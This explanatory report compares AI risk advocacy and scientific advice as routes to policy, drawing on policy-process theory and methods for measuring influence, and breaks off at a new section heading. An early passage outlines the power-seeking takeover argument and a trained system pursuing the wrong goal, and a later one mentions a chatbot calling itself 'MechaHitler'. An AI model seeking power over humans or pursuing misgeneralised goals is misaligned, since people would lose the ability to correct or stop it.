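# How AI risk advocacy and scenario forecasts influence policy, compared with scientific advice

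## The two routes by which warnings about AI reach governments

Governments receive warnings about advanced artificial intelligence by two routes. On the advocacy route, people try to change what the public or officials think or do about the dangers of AI. They write scenarios of how the technology might develop, with dates, make explanatory videos, gather signatures for open letters, hold protests and lobby legislators. On the scientific route, researchers publish in peer-reviewed journals, appointed experts assess the evidence or advise ministers, and government institutes test AI systems. The same warning often reaches governments by both routes, and some of the people who give it use both.

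Most of the warnings concern loss of control, misuse or rapid disruption. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Misuse means that people use AI to attack others, especially through computer networks or with biological agents. Rapid disruption means that work, markets or the balance of power between states change faster than institutions can adapt.

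Loss of control is the most disputed of these. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version of the argument, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems with the goals people want will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over humans, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the claim that faulty systems will seek power over humans. He argues that power helps with many goals, as money does, but most people who would like more money do not rob banks, because they also care about other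 things. Those who accept the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training (one learned to open chests with keys, but later collected keys and ignored the chests) and to the difficulty of detecting such errors. Thorstad accepts that these errors happen but says no one has shown that they would grow to a catastrophic scale.

An official cannot settle a dispute like this by looking up the answer, so it matters a good deal who is doing the telling.

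### Who works on each route

Forecasting groups write concrete predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published the best-known scenario, AI 2027, in 2025. Video makers such as the YouTube channel Rational Animations explain arguments about AI risk to newcomers. Campaign groups ask for particular decisions. ControlAI briefs legislators in private, and PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to the development of the most capable systems. Think tanks write policy papers and brief officials. They are the hardest to classify because some, like the Centre for the Governance of AI, also publish academic research.

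Much of advocates' daily work involves little public argument. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take such jobs, describes the work as mostly finding shared interests and building coalitions around them. Advocates meet lawmakers' staff, negotiate over amendments, recruit other groups and persuade volunteers to call their representatives. One expert told the organisation, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." The guide acknowledges that advocates may never learn whose effort counted, because several groups often work on the same decision and claim partial credit for it.

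Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a 2025 finding by the research group Social Change Lab that most advocacy on AI safety had been driven by experts and aimed at insiders rather than the general public. Protests came later, and in 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, one for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Opponents of regulation use the advocacy route too. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry.

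On the scientific route, journals such as *Science* and *Nature* publish peer-reviewed research, as do the large machine-learning conferences for much of the technical work. Assessment reports gather that research for governments. The main one is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The older model for such reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Officials can also consult standing or temporary expert panels, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI or a committee of the US National Academies. Testing institutes produce their own evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from leading AI companies to evaluate models, and other countries then set up similar bodies.

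### How a problem becomes policy

Political scientists commonly divide policymaking into stages. A problem first gets onto the agenda, the short list of matters that officials are actively working on. Officials and legislators then draft a response, a legislature or minister adopts it, and agencies implement it. A proposal that succeeds at one stage can still fail at the next. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes work by Michael Howlett and colleagues on who takes part at each stage. Many people can take part while an issue is getting onto the agenda. Drafting and decision are limited to those with formal authority, and more people take part again during implementation. A video with millions of viewers therefore has its best chance of influencing policy while the agenda is being set, and a legal adviser with one good contact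 has theirs during drafting and decision.

The stages suggest an orderly sequence, which real governments seldom follow. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations as places where problems, solutions and decision-makers exist more or less separately and combine unpredictably. The political scientist John Kingdon built on this in 1984. He pictured three streams running through government at once:

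- The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to see as problems they should deal with, whether because of an accident, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme.
- The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists work over and which fare better if they are technically sound and easy to carry out.
- The politics stream holds elections, changes in public mood and pressure from organised interests.

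Change becomes possible when the three come together in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident. Officials see a problem, but if nobody has a workable bill ready, or the governing party has no reason to act, they turn to other issues and the window closes.

Kingdon argued that the streams are joined by "policy entrepreneurs", who push an idea and wait for (or make) the right moment. Later writers distinguish visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and campaigners, from hidden ones, such as academics and analysts. Åsa Knaggård added the "problem broker", who uses knowledge, values and emotion to make others see a condition as a public problem, without necessarily offering a solution. Many scenario writers and video makers fit her description.

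Signé describes several limits of this account. Thomas Birkland found that a crisis does not open a window by itself, since much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it and whether the cause of the harm is clear. Nicole Herweg and colleagues separated the joining that puts a proposal on the agenda from a second joining that gets it adopted, where vetoes and party numbers matter. A more basic complaint is that researchers can fit the framework to almost any outcome after the event, which makes it better for describing a decision than for proving what caused it.

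One study in the review, by Daniel Schiff (2024), compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in the US Congress. It found that the public led policymakers on AI as a whole and on its economic side, but not on ethics, even though Congress was paying more attention to ethical debates at the time. Politicians may be responding selectively to public signals that match what they already care about.

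### Experts with a shared aim

Kingdon's streams do not explain why officials would trust one set of experts over another. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, argues that when a problem is technical and its effects spread in ways nobody fully understands, governments may not know what their own interests are, let alone how to pursue them. After a shock, they look for people who can explain causes and likely consequences. Haas called one kind of group that does this an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise who can speak with authority on what their knowledge means for policy.

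Members of such a community share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy aim they pursue because they think it will improve human welfare. They gain influence by interpreting the problem for officials. If they take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

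According to Haas, some leaders ask for expert advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails. Even then, he thought, the experts may push policy further than the leaders intended.

Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups by their causal beliefs (about how things work) and principled beliefs (about what is right).

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
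|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

He also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In his example, whale biologists, whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners all took part in the debate over whaling, but only the biologists were an epistemic community.

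People who warn about AI are hard to place in this table. Machine-learning researchers as a whole look like a profession, with common methods and no common policy aim. The smaller group who think loss of control is a serious danger, and want governments to act on it, resembles Haas's example of the Keynesians within economics. Haas also required members to agree on a knowledge base, and this group may agree enough to qualify. But a critic such as Thorstad, who rejects a central causal claim, could reasonably see a social movement that includes many scientists. Haas let each community set its own standards of validity, so he left open whose agreement should count.

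Haas's term "epistemic community" can apply to either route, because such a community has a policy aim by definition and can pursue it through a panel or a campaign. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that Haas had allowed for any profession with a strong claim to knowledge that society values, but that most later research had narrowed the idea to groups of scientists.

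### Advocates and honest brokers

In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2012) considers the roles an individual adviser can take, using the example of a visitor who wants somewhere to eat dinner. A "pure scientist" hands the visitor the government's dietary guidelines and takes no interest in the choice. A review in American Scientist applies the example to the other three roles. A "science arbiter" answers whatever questions the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An "honest broker" gives information on all the restaurants and leaves the visitor to choose.

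In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke defines the advocate by a desire to reduce the range of choice, often to a single outcome, and the honest broker by a desire to clarify or expand it. He considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as though it followed from the science alone. He warns in his book's closing chapter that issue advocacy often takes this form.

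Haas's account complicates the distinction between advice and advocacy, because his experts gain much of their power by narrowing the choice, telling officials which options will not work. An expert who tells a minister that voluntary safety testing cannot catch dangerous models, for example, has removed an option. This is useful advice if the evidence is strong and advocacy if it is weak, but the minister may be unable to tell which.

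Other critics doubt that honest brokers exist. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* describes the ideal broker as having no stake in the outcome. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", an analyst who accepts that all analysis serves some interests over others and still tries to help solve the common problem. The criticism is a serious one for AI, where a testing institute may have to recruit from the companies whose models it examines. Pielke partly concedes the point, saying that one person can rarely act as arbiter or broker on a contested issue and that committees do it best, ideally legitimate ones with good connections to policymakers.

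### Two hard cases

Campaign letters belong to the advocacy route and the International AI Safety Report to the scientific route, even when the same scientist contributes to both, because they are produced differently. In 2023 leading AI researchers signed public statements organised by two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio signed both statements and also chairs the report, and 80,000 Hours names him as an expert who advocates alongside his research. The organisers of a letter write the text and invite people to sign, and those who disagree do not sign. For the report, governments nominate experts who comment on the drafts, and the writers have to deal with objections from people they did not choose.

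The other case that is hard to classify is a campaign group that publishes data. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on matters such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. 80,000 Hours cites it as an example of a corporate campaign. The scores may be accurate, and an official may learn more from them than from a journal article. But the institute decides what to measure, chooses any outside experts who do the grading, and can publish the results without an independent body's approval. The index therefore stays on the advocacy route until someone else checks the data under rules the institute does not control.

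Procedure is a better way to sort these cases than credentials or motives, because it is easier for outsiders to check who appointed the authors, who reviewed the work, and who had to agree before it was published. Credentials are a poor guide because professors write campaign letters and campaign groups employ good researchers. Motives are no better, since stealth advocates hide theirs. Procedures also vary within the scientific route. Journals require review but don't appoint authors. A testing institute answers to a government and may publish without outside review. The IPCC has the most extensive procedure, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

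Following a scientific procedure does not guarantee neutrality. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy. If he was right, the IPCC is still a scientific body because of its procedure, but it did part of its job badly.

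## What counts as influence on policy, and how it can be inferred

An actor influences a policy when the policy would have turned out differently without that actor. Knowing which route a warning took is therefore not enough to show that it had influence. The difference may be small, such as a bill passing a year earlier or with a higher fine than it would have without a certain campaign group. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) defines influence slightly more narrowly, as shaping a decision in line with one's own preferences. A campaign that changes a policy by provoking a backlash has influence under the first definition but not under Dür's.

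Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a campaign group, so they have to infer it. Access, attention, agreement and citation are easier to measure, but none of them proves influence. A group has access if officials meet it, but some officials meet any group. J. D. Vance's remark that he had read AI 2027 is evidence that it had his attention. An official who agrees with a group may have held the same view before he heard of it, and a minister who quotes a report may have looked for the quotation after settling the policy. Each of these signs makes influence somewhat more likely, but a group can also have influence without any of them. Dür gives the example of the European Union's farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to a reform before it proposes one. The lobbies then shape the proposal without doing anything that a researcher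 could observe.

A group that seems to have failed may still have had influence. If companies want a bill dropped, campaigners want it strengthened, and it passes unchanged, both may have had large effects that cancelled out. Dür adds that groups can influence policy by lobbying officials, changing public opinion or helping to choose who holds office, and that businesses also have influence simply because governments want them to invest. A researcher who looks only at the final vote will miss what a group did while officials were still deciding what to propose.

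### What officials do with research

Carol Weiss studied how the US government used social research, and in a 1979 article she distinguished seven meanings of "use" (summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*). Most later writers work with a shorter list. Alkin and King's *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* describes how the field of programme evaluation settled on three broad categories: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

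Instrumental use means that officials rely on a finding to make a decision. Weiss thought this was rare because it requires many conditions to be met at once. Someone with authority must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The research must be clear, arrive before that person decides, and not conflict with strong political interests. She found that when a single study did have a direct effect, it was usually on a minor decision.

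Conceptual use means that research changes how officials see a problem. In an earlier article, Weiss wrote that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. She believed that most social research has its effect this way, as ideas spread gradually among informed people. She had some reservations about this, because wrong ideas spread in the same way and sensational findings can crowd out important ones.

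In symbolic use, officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* calls this political use. Haas noticed the same habit in leaders who ask for expert advice. Research used this way has almost no effect on what leaders want to do, although it may help them win the vote.

Weiss was writing about social science, but officials can use a scenario or a video in the same ways. A testing institute's finding that a model helps novices make a pathogen could bear directly on a decision about releasing the model. A scenario seldom contains such a finding, so any effect it has is more likely to be conceptual. That kind of influence is hard to study, because an official who comes to see AI differently may leave no record of the change. Landry and colleagues, in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, repeat a criticism that conceptual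 and symbolic use are catch-all categories. If a report left no trace in a decision, its supporters can always say that it changed how people thought. To support that claim, they would need separate evidence, such as what the same officials said about the problem before and after reading the report.

### Process tracing

Researchers who use process tracing try to reconstruct the steps that led to a single decision. When they study a campaign group, they find out what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded, how much of its request ended up in the law and whether it was pleased with the result. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study, which argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, helped to get the Single European Act passed. She pointed to the group's access to the main decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in the decisions, and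 the timing of its campaign.

It is possible to put numbers on this kind of reasoning. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, sets out the method, which uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If H is the claim that the group shaped the bill and E is a piece of evidence, then:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ (P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H))

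Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the group shaped the bill. An official then says that he read the group's work. The researcher thinks there is a 0.9 chance that he would say this if the group had shaped the bill, and a 0.6 chance that he would say it even if the group had not, because officials read a great deal. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.9 gives 0.27, and multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 gives 0.42. The new probability is 0.27 divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.39, which is only slightly higher than before the remark.

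Suppose the researcher instead finds an earlier draft by the group with the same unusual wording as the bill. The chance of finding such a draft is 0.6 if the group shaped the bill, since some groups work only through conversation, and only 0.05 if it did not. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.18 divided by 0.215, or about 0.84, that the group shaped the bill.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the group shaped the bill | Chance of it if not | Probability if the researcher finds it | Probability if it is missing |
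|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official says he read the group's work | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Group's draft matches the bill's unusual wording | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for the remark and 12 for the draft. Bennett calls evidence like the draft a "smoking gun", because finding it strengthens the claim more than failing to find it weakens the claim. The remark is closer to his "hoop test", because it adds little support, but the claim would be much weaker if the official said he had never heard of the group. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability to about 0.89 if they are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, the official had read nothing by the group except the draft and mentioned the group only because a journalist had pointed out the matching words.

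Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, warn against testing a claim only against its negation, because a negation such as "the group did not shape the bill" covers many different explanations. For example, the group and the legislators may both have copied the wording from an older law. The chance of a match might then be 0.5 rather than 0.05, and if this were the only serious rival explanation, the draft would raise the probability that the group shaped the bill only from 0.3 to about 0.34. A researcher should therefore look for the older law before treating the draft as strong evidence, and check the dates in case the group copied from the bill.

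Fairfield and Charman also recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said something, and then asking how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. An official who wants to seem well informed may claim to have read a famous scenario whether or not he has. They suggest that decisive evidence should be about a thousand times likelier under one explanation than under its rival, far above the twelve times for the matching draft.

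Critics say that such numbers give a false sense of precision, and Fairfield and Charman agree that the choice of numbers in qualitative research is partly arbitrary. Still, two people who disagree about whether the group shaped the bill can use the numbers to see whether they started from different assumptions or read the same draft differently.

Dür thinks that process tracing tends to underestimate influence. Much lobbying happens in private, and a researcher who cannot find one link in the causal chain may conclude that the link never existed. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. In one study he discusses, an oil companies' forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution, and the fund was not set up. The study still concluded that the forum had little influence, because it had affected only technical questions. Each case also takes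 so much work that researchers can study only a few, and they tend to choose the most contentious ones, which may not be typical.

### Asking participants who mattered

A quicker method is to survey groups about their own influence or that of others, or to ask outside experts to rate the groups' influence. Dür calls this "attributed influence". Its advantage is that respondents can take every channel into account, including private conversations that left no documents. Its main weakness is that it measures what people believe about influence.

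Their beliefs can also be self-serving. Groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence, because they want to impress members and donors. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that in AI advocacy, several groups often claim partial credit for the same decision. A group may also play down its influence so that opponents do not organise against it. Officials like to say that they made up their own minds. An official might also credit a respected scientific panel with an idea he first heard from a lobbyist, or praise a campaign because he wants to please its supporters. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups.

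Outside experts have less reason to flatter anyone, but they may repeat findings from earlier studies or common beliefs, such as that large companies are powerful. A single famous case can also bias an expert's view of a group's overall influence, especially with AI, where a few episodes have drawn most of the coverage.

### Preference attainment

Researchers can infer influence without interviewing people about it by comparing the final decision with what each actor wanted, a method called preference attainment. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, writes that the literature has recently converged on this method, after decades of using dozens of definitions of influence and about as many ways to measure it. The method can detect influence that leaves no visible trace, because any influence should show up in the outcome. Researchers can also apply it to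 many decisions at once, so errors in individual cases may cancel out.

It can also give credit to an actor who was lucky. For example, a scale of strictness for AI laws might run from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete ban), with the existing law at 20. After a serious accident, legislators plan a new law at 70. A safety group also wants 70, but no official ever meets it or reads its work. AI companies want 10, lobby hard and get the law down to 60. The group ends up 10 points from its goal and the companies 50 points from theirs, so the group appears more influential. But the group had no effect on the law, while the companies moved it by 10 points.

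Some researchers also take account of the "reversion point", the rule that would apply if nobody made a decision. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that doing so changes which groups appear successful. It does not solve the problem in the imagined case, where the reversion point is the existing law at 20. By that measure, the group gained 40 points and the companies lost 40, although only the companies influenced the outcome. The right comparison is with 70, the law that legislators would have passed without any lobbying.

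One study that Dür describes comes closer to this. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz studied how national positions on 15 European Commission proposals changed. They compared each group's distance from the responsible ministry's first position with its distance from the country's final position. If legislators in the imagined case had published their plan at 70, this measure would give the companies a gain of 10 and the group a loss of 10, correctly identifying the companies as the ones with influence. The measure would fail if the legislators had already softened their plan because they expected the companies to object. It would also miss any influence the companies had by helping to elect those legislators.

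Measuring influence by how close a group's position is to the outcome also underrates groups with extreme demands. Suppose a group wants a complete ban, at 100 on the scale, and moves a law from 40 to 60. It is still 40 points from its goal, while a moderate group that wanted 60 all along and did nothing gets a perfect score. Dür makes this criticism of a method that compares actors in pairs and credits whichever was closer to the outcome. In an application to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan, perhaps because its position was so far from theirs. The same bias would count against campaigners who want a halt to AI development. Some groups also ask for more than they want as a bargaining tactic, so researchers may have trouble identifying their real positions.

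For these reasons, many researchers prefer to say they measure success rather than influence. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) argue in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking. This does not by itself mean that citizen groups caused more of the outcomes, because public opinion may already have been on their side.

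Dür suggests combining methods, since preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it. One approach he cites combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other participants and the researcher's own reconstruction. The result is more believable when the methods agree, but there is no rule for deciding between them when they don't, so the researcher has to work out which one is missing something.

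### Comparing the texts of bills

Computers can search thousands of bills for shared passages, which makes evidence like the matching draft easier to find. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes a model trained on artificial examples and on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes of similarity. The researchers first compared subsections, then extended the comparison to whole sections and bills. They suggest that scholars could use the method to discover when bills that look different come from the same idea or interest group.

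Another approach is to look for signs of lobbying in the wording of bills. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) used records of lobbying in the United States to train programs to tell lobbied bills from others. The programs were right in up to 88 per cent of cases, and did best with heavily lobbied bills. The researchers assumed that lobbying changes the text. But lobbyists also choose which bills to work on. Tax bills, for example, attract lobbyists, so a program could do well by learning to recognise tax bills, even if lobbyists had no effect on the wording.

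Text comparison works best when a group writes its own draft. Researchers could apply it to a proposal such as the British superintelligence bill (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) if they could obtain the earlier versions. It would be much less useful for measuring the influence of a video that persuaded a legislator to write a bill in her own words. A shared passage shows where the wording came from, but not necessarily why the bill exists. If a legislator had already decided to regulate AI and borrowed a convenient clause, the group that wrote the clause influenced the bill's content but not the decision to introduce it.

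### Counting citations in policy documents

For research, there is more direct written evidence, because many policy documents have reference lists. The largest collection of these documents is Overton, a database of citations in reports by governments, international organisations, think tanks and others. Szomszor and Adie (2022) found that Overton's citation counts agree with peer reviewers' ratings of research impact in some disciplines, though Adie works for Overton.

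Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined all 17.5 million documents in the database as of June 2025. Only 7.7 per cent cited any scholarly work, and 10.6 per cent cited another policy document. Among government documents, which make up most of the database, 4.7 per cent cited scholarly work, compared with 20.9 per cent of documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0 per cent of those from think tanks. Documents about health and the economy cited research most often, and those about law cited it least.

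Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, started from the research instead. They took 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents in Overton had cited 3.9 per cent of them by June 2020. The share was 12.34 per cent in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.93 per cent in mathematics and computer science. For conference proceedings papers it was lower still, at about 0.4 per cent. Older publications were more likely to have been cited, at 6.47 per cent of those from 2010 compared with 0.78 per cent of those from 2019.

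These results suggest that citation counts will understate the influence of AI research in particular. Much of it appears at conferences, and the research most relevant to current systems is usually recent. Fang and colleagues' data also end before most of today's AI policy was written.

Comparisons between years can also mislead. In June 2020, about 14.5 per cent of the documents in Overton cited at least one scientific publication, nearly twice the 2025 figure. But the database had grown from 2.73 million documents to 17.5 million, and Murat and colleagues point out that government documents, which rarely cite research, made up a growing share of it. The drop therefore doesn't show that governments stopped reading science.

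Citation counts are a poor way to compare the influence of scientific advice and advocacy because they miss much of what advocates do. As *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) explains, the Overton database counts a scholarly reference only if the cited work has a digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers give to journal articles and some other works. Most videos and scenario websites do not have one. Overton can record a reference to a think tank's report if that report is also in the database, but it cannot record a conversation. Officials may also act on something they read without citing it.

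Citation counts can also overstate influence. Overton treats think-tank reports as policy documents, so a paper can have "policy citations" even if no government has mentioned it. A ministry may add references to a report after making its decision, which would be symbolic use. A citation is good evidence that someone involved in writing the document knew the research existed, but not that they read it.

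Nobody appears to have published a count of what AI policy documents specifically cite. The closest study is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. It measured how many documents mentioned each of 24 kinds of risk and 14 sectors of the economy, and how thoroughly they covered them. The study calls this "documentary attention", which can help show which dangers officials wrote about, but not where they got the idea.

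### When several causes act at once

Causes may be hard to separate even with good documents and honest witnesses. Suppose a new AI model is very good at breaking into computer networks. Within a month, campaigners release a video about it, a scientific panel publishes a warning, and then a minister announces compulsory testing. The minister may have been reacting to the model, as the campaigners and scientists were, which would make the model a common cause of all three events. Timing was part of Cowles's evidence about the industrialists, but it cannot rule out a common cause by itself.

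The campaigners have a stronger claim to have influenced policy if ministers in several countries heard about the same model and only those the campaigners had briefed chose compulsory testing. But the campaigners may have chosen to brief ministers who already seemed sympathetic. A minister's own papers would be stronger evidence if they showed that she had planned a voluntary scheme after learning about the model and changed her mind after the briefing.

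The model and the campaign may also have depended on each other. In Kingdon's account, an accident opens a policy window, but nothing happens unless someone has a proposal ready. If the minister would have acted only with both the new model and the campaigners' proposal, then each was necessary for the law, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it each caused.

The opposite problem arises when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Say a scientific panel and a campaign group both recommend compulsory testing, and either could have persuaded the minister alone. She would still have acted if only one of them had made the recommendation. On a strict reading of the counterfactual definition, neither had any influence, although together they clearly did.

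There are two ways to deal with this. One is to ask what would have happened without either the panel or the group, which gives their joint influence but not each one's share. The other is to describe the outcome in more detail. For example, the panel may have made no difference to whether the minister required testing but determined which dangers the tests had to cover, while the group may have got the law passed a year sooner. Fairfield and Charman suggest making overlapping explanations more exact in a similar way. A researcher can ask whether the evidence best fits the claim that the panel mattered most, that the group mattered most, or that they mattered about equally, instead of asking which one was responsible.

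## How many people explainers reach, and whether they change minds

Explainers are videos, books, sites and articles that present arguments about AI risk to people who do not work on AI. Their makers usually know their reach, measured by how often people open or watch them. Persuasion, the change in belief that a message causes, is harder to measure because researchers must estimate what the same people would have thought without the message. A large audience is weak evidence of persuasion, since viewers may leave after a minute or may have already agreed.

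### Views and watch hours

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its video about AI 2027, released in 2025 on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. The organisation had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December the video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time. It cost about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time, or $0.11 per hour watched. A second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000 and drew 2.7 million views. 80,000 Hours puts its cost at $0.39 per hour watched.

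A video's view count can exceed the number of people who watched it, because someone who watches twice is counted twice. The average view of the AI 2027 video lasted roughly ten minutes, or 29 per cent of its length, so many viewers probably did not reach the closing section on what they could do about the problem.

80,000 Hours credits the result partly to professional film-making and partly to the subject. AI 2027 does seem to have drawn viewers regardless of who presented it. The BBC World Service's video about the scenario was also unusually successful, and another YouTuber's video on it did about eight times as well as that channel's average.

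The organisation says it has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what people do, and it has not settled on a final measure of success. It estimates that an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At $0.11 per hour watched, the equivalent of one reading hour would cost between $0.33 and $33. Nearly all of that hundredfold range comes from uncertainty about the effect of watching, since the number of hours watched is known fairly well.

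Campaigners who lack a large audience can pay to reach one through other creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

Similar messages can also reach very different numbers of people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, published a warning that passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Fortune calls nearly identical, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days. Fortune attributes the difference more to the political climate than to the argument.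 Coxon's 100 million views are not comparable to the 8.9 million for AI 2027, because viewing a short post takes much less attention than watching a video for ten minutes.

### The price of a viewer's minute

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to put different channels on one scale. Their model was GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. They proposed this measure:

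Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Where creators did not supply their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watched a third of a video. The three Q terms are judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for viewers with more influence or more relevant talent.
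- Qf is fidelity, meaning how well a minute of the video conveys an important message. The standard of comparison is an average minute by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Someone who would trade four minutes of a video for one of his would give it 0.25.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values. It runs from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants people to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

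Michaël Trazzi's TikTok channel mostly posts clips from interviews about AI. Between mid-June and 10 September 2025, people watched 4.15 million minutes of it. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000 by valuing Trazzi's time at $2,000 a week for 13 weeks, although Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks he had worked under a grant. At $26,000, the channel got about 160 minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave it a combined quality weight of 0.1, which reduces the result to 16. Trazzi argued for weights of 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1.0 and leave the result at about 160.

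Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and that paying YouTube to promote a video buys about 8 ordinary minutes per dollar. Trazzi's clips are only about twice as good as an advertisement under their weights, but match the good channels under his own. Trazzi had an obvious interest in the higher number, but neither side had much evidence for its weights. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, largely because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and they all mentioned Miles first. Abramovitch had met most of them at gatherings in San Francisco, and he accepted that this biased the answers.

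Some of the supposedly objective inputs were also unreliable. The first published figure for Trazzi's TikTok minutes was too low by a factor of almost ten. Miles commented that the post had overestimated his funding more than threefold and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He estimated that together these errors understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Abramovitch and Chen had invited such corrections and urged readers to use their own weights.

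Michael Dickens, another commenter, objected to counting minutes because the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone has ever acted because of a one-minute video.

If the aim is action, it would make more sense to count actions, as *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed. Its example was a video by the channel Siliconversations, devoted entirely to urging viewers to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to at least 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. Trazzi believed, from conversations with those involved, that a video by ControlAI and Rational Animations with 1.4 million views had produced many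 fewer emails. Emails are at least aimed at people who make policy, but counting them doesn't show whether anyone read them.

Abramovitch and Chen suggest that their audience weight, which is 1 by default, could be as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president. The billion is a guess, but it would make one minute of the president's time count about twelve times as much as the 84 million minutes people spent on the AI 2027 video, if that video's audience had the default weight. A few viewers with power over a decision could plausibly matter more than millions of others, and 80,000 Hours does not know who its viewers are.

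### How much online video is about extinction

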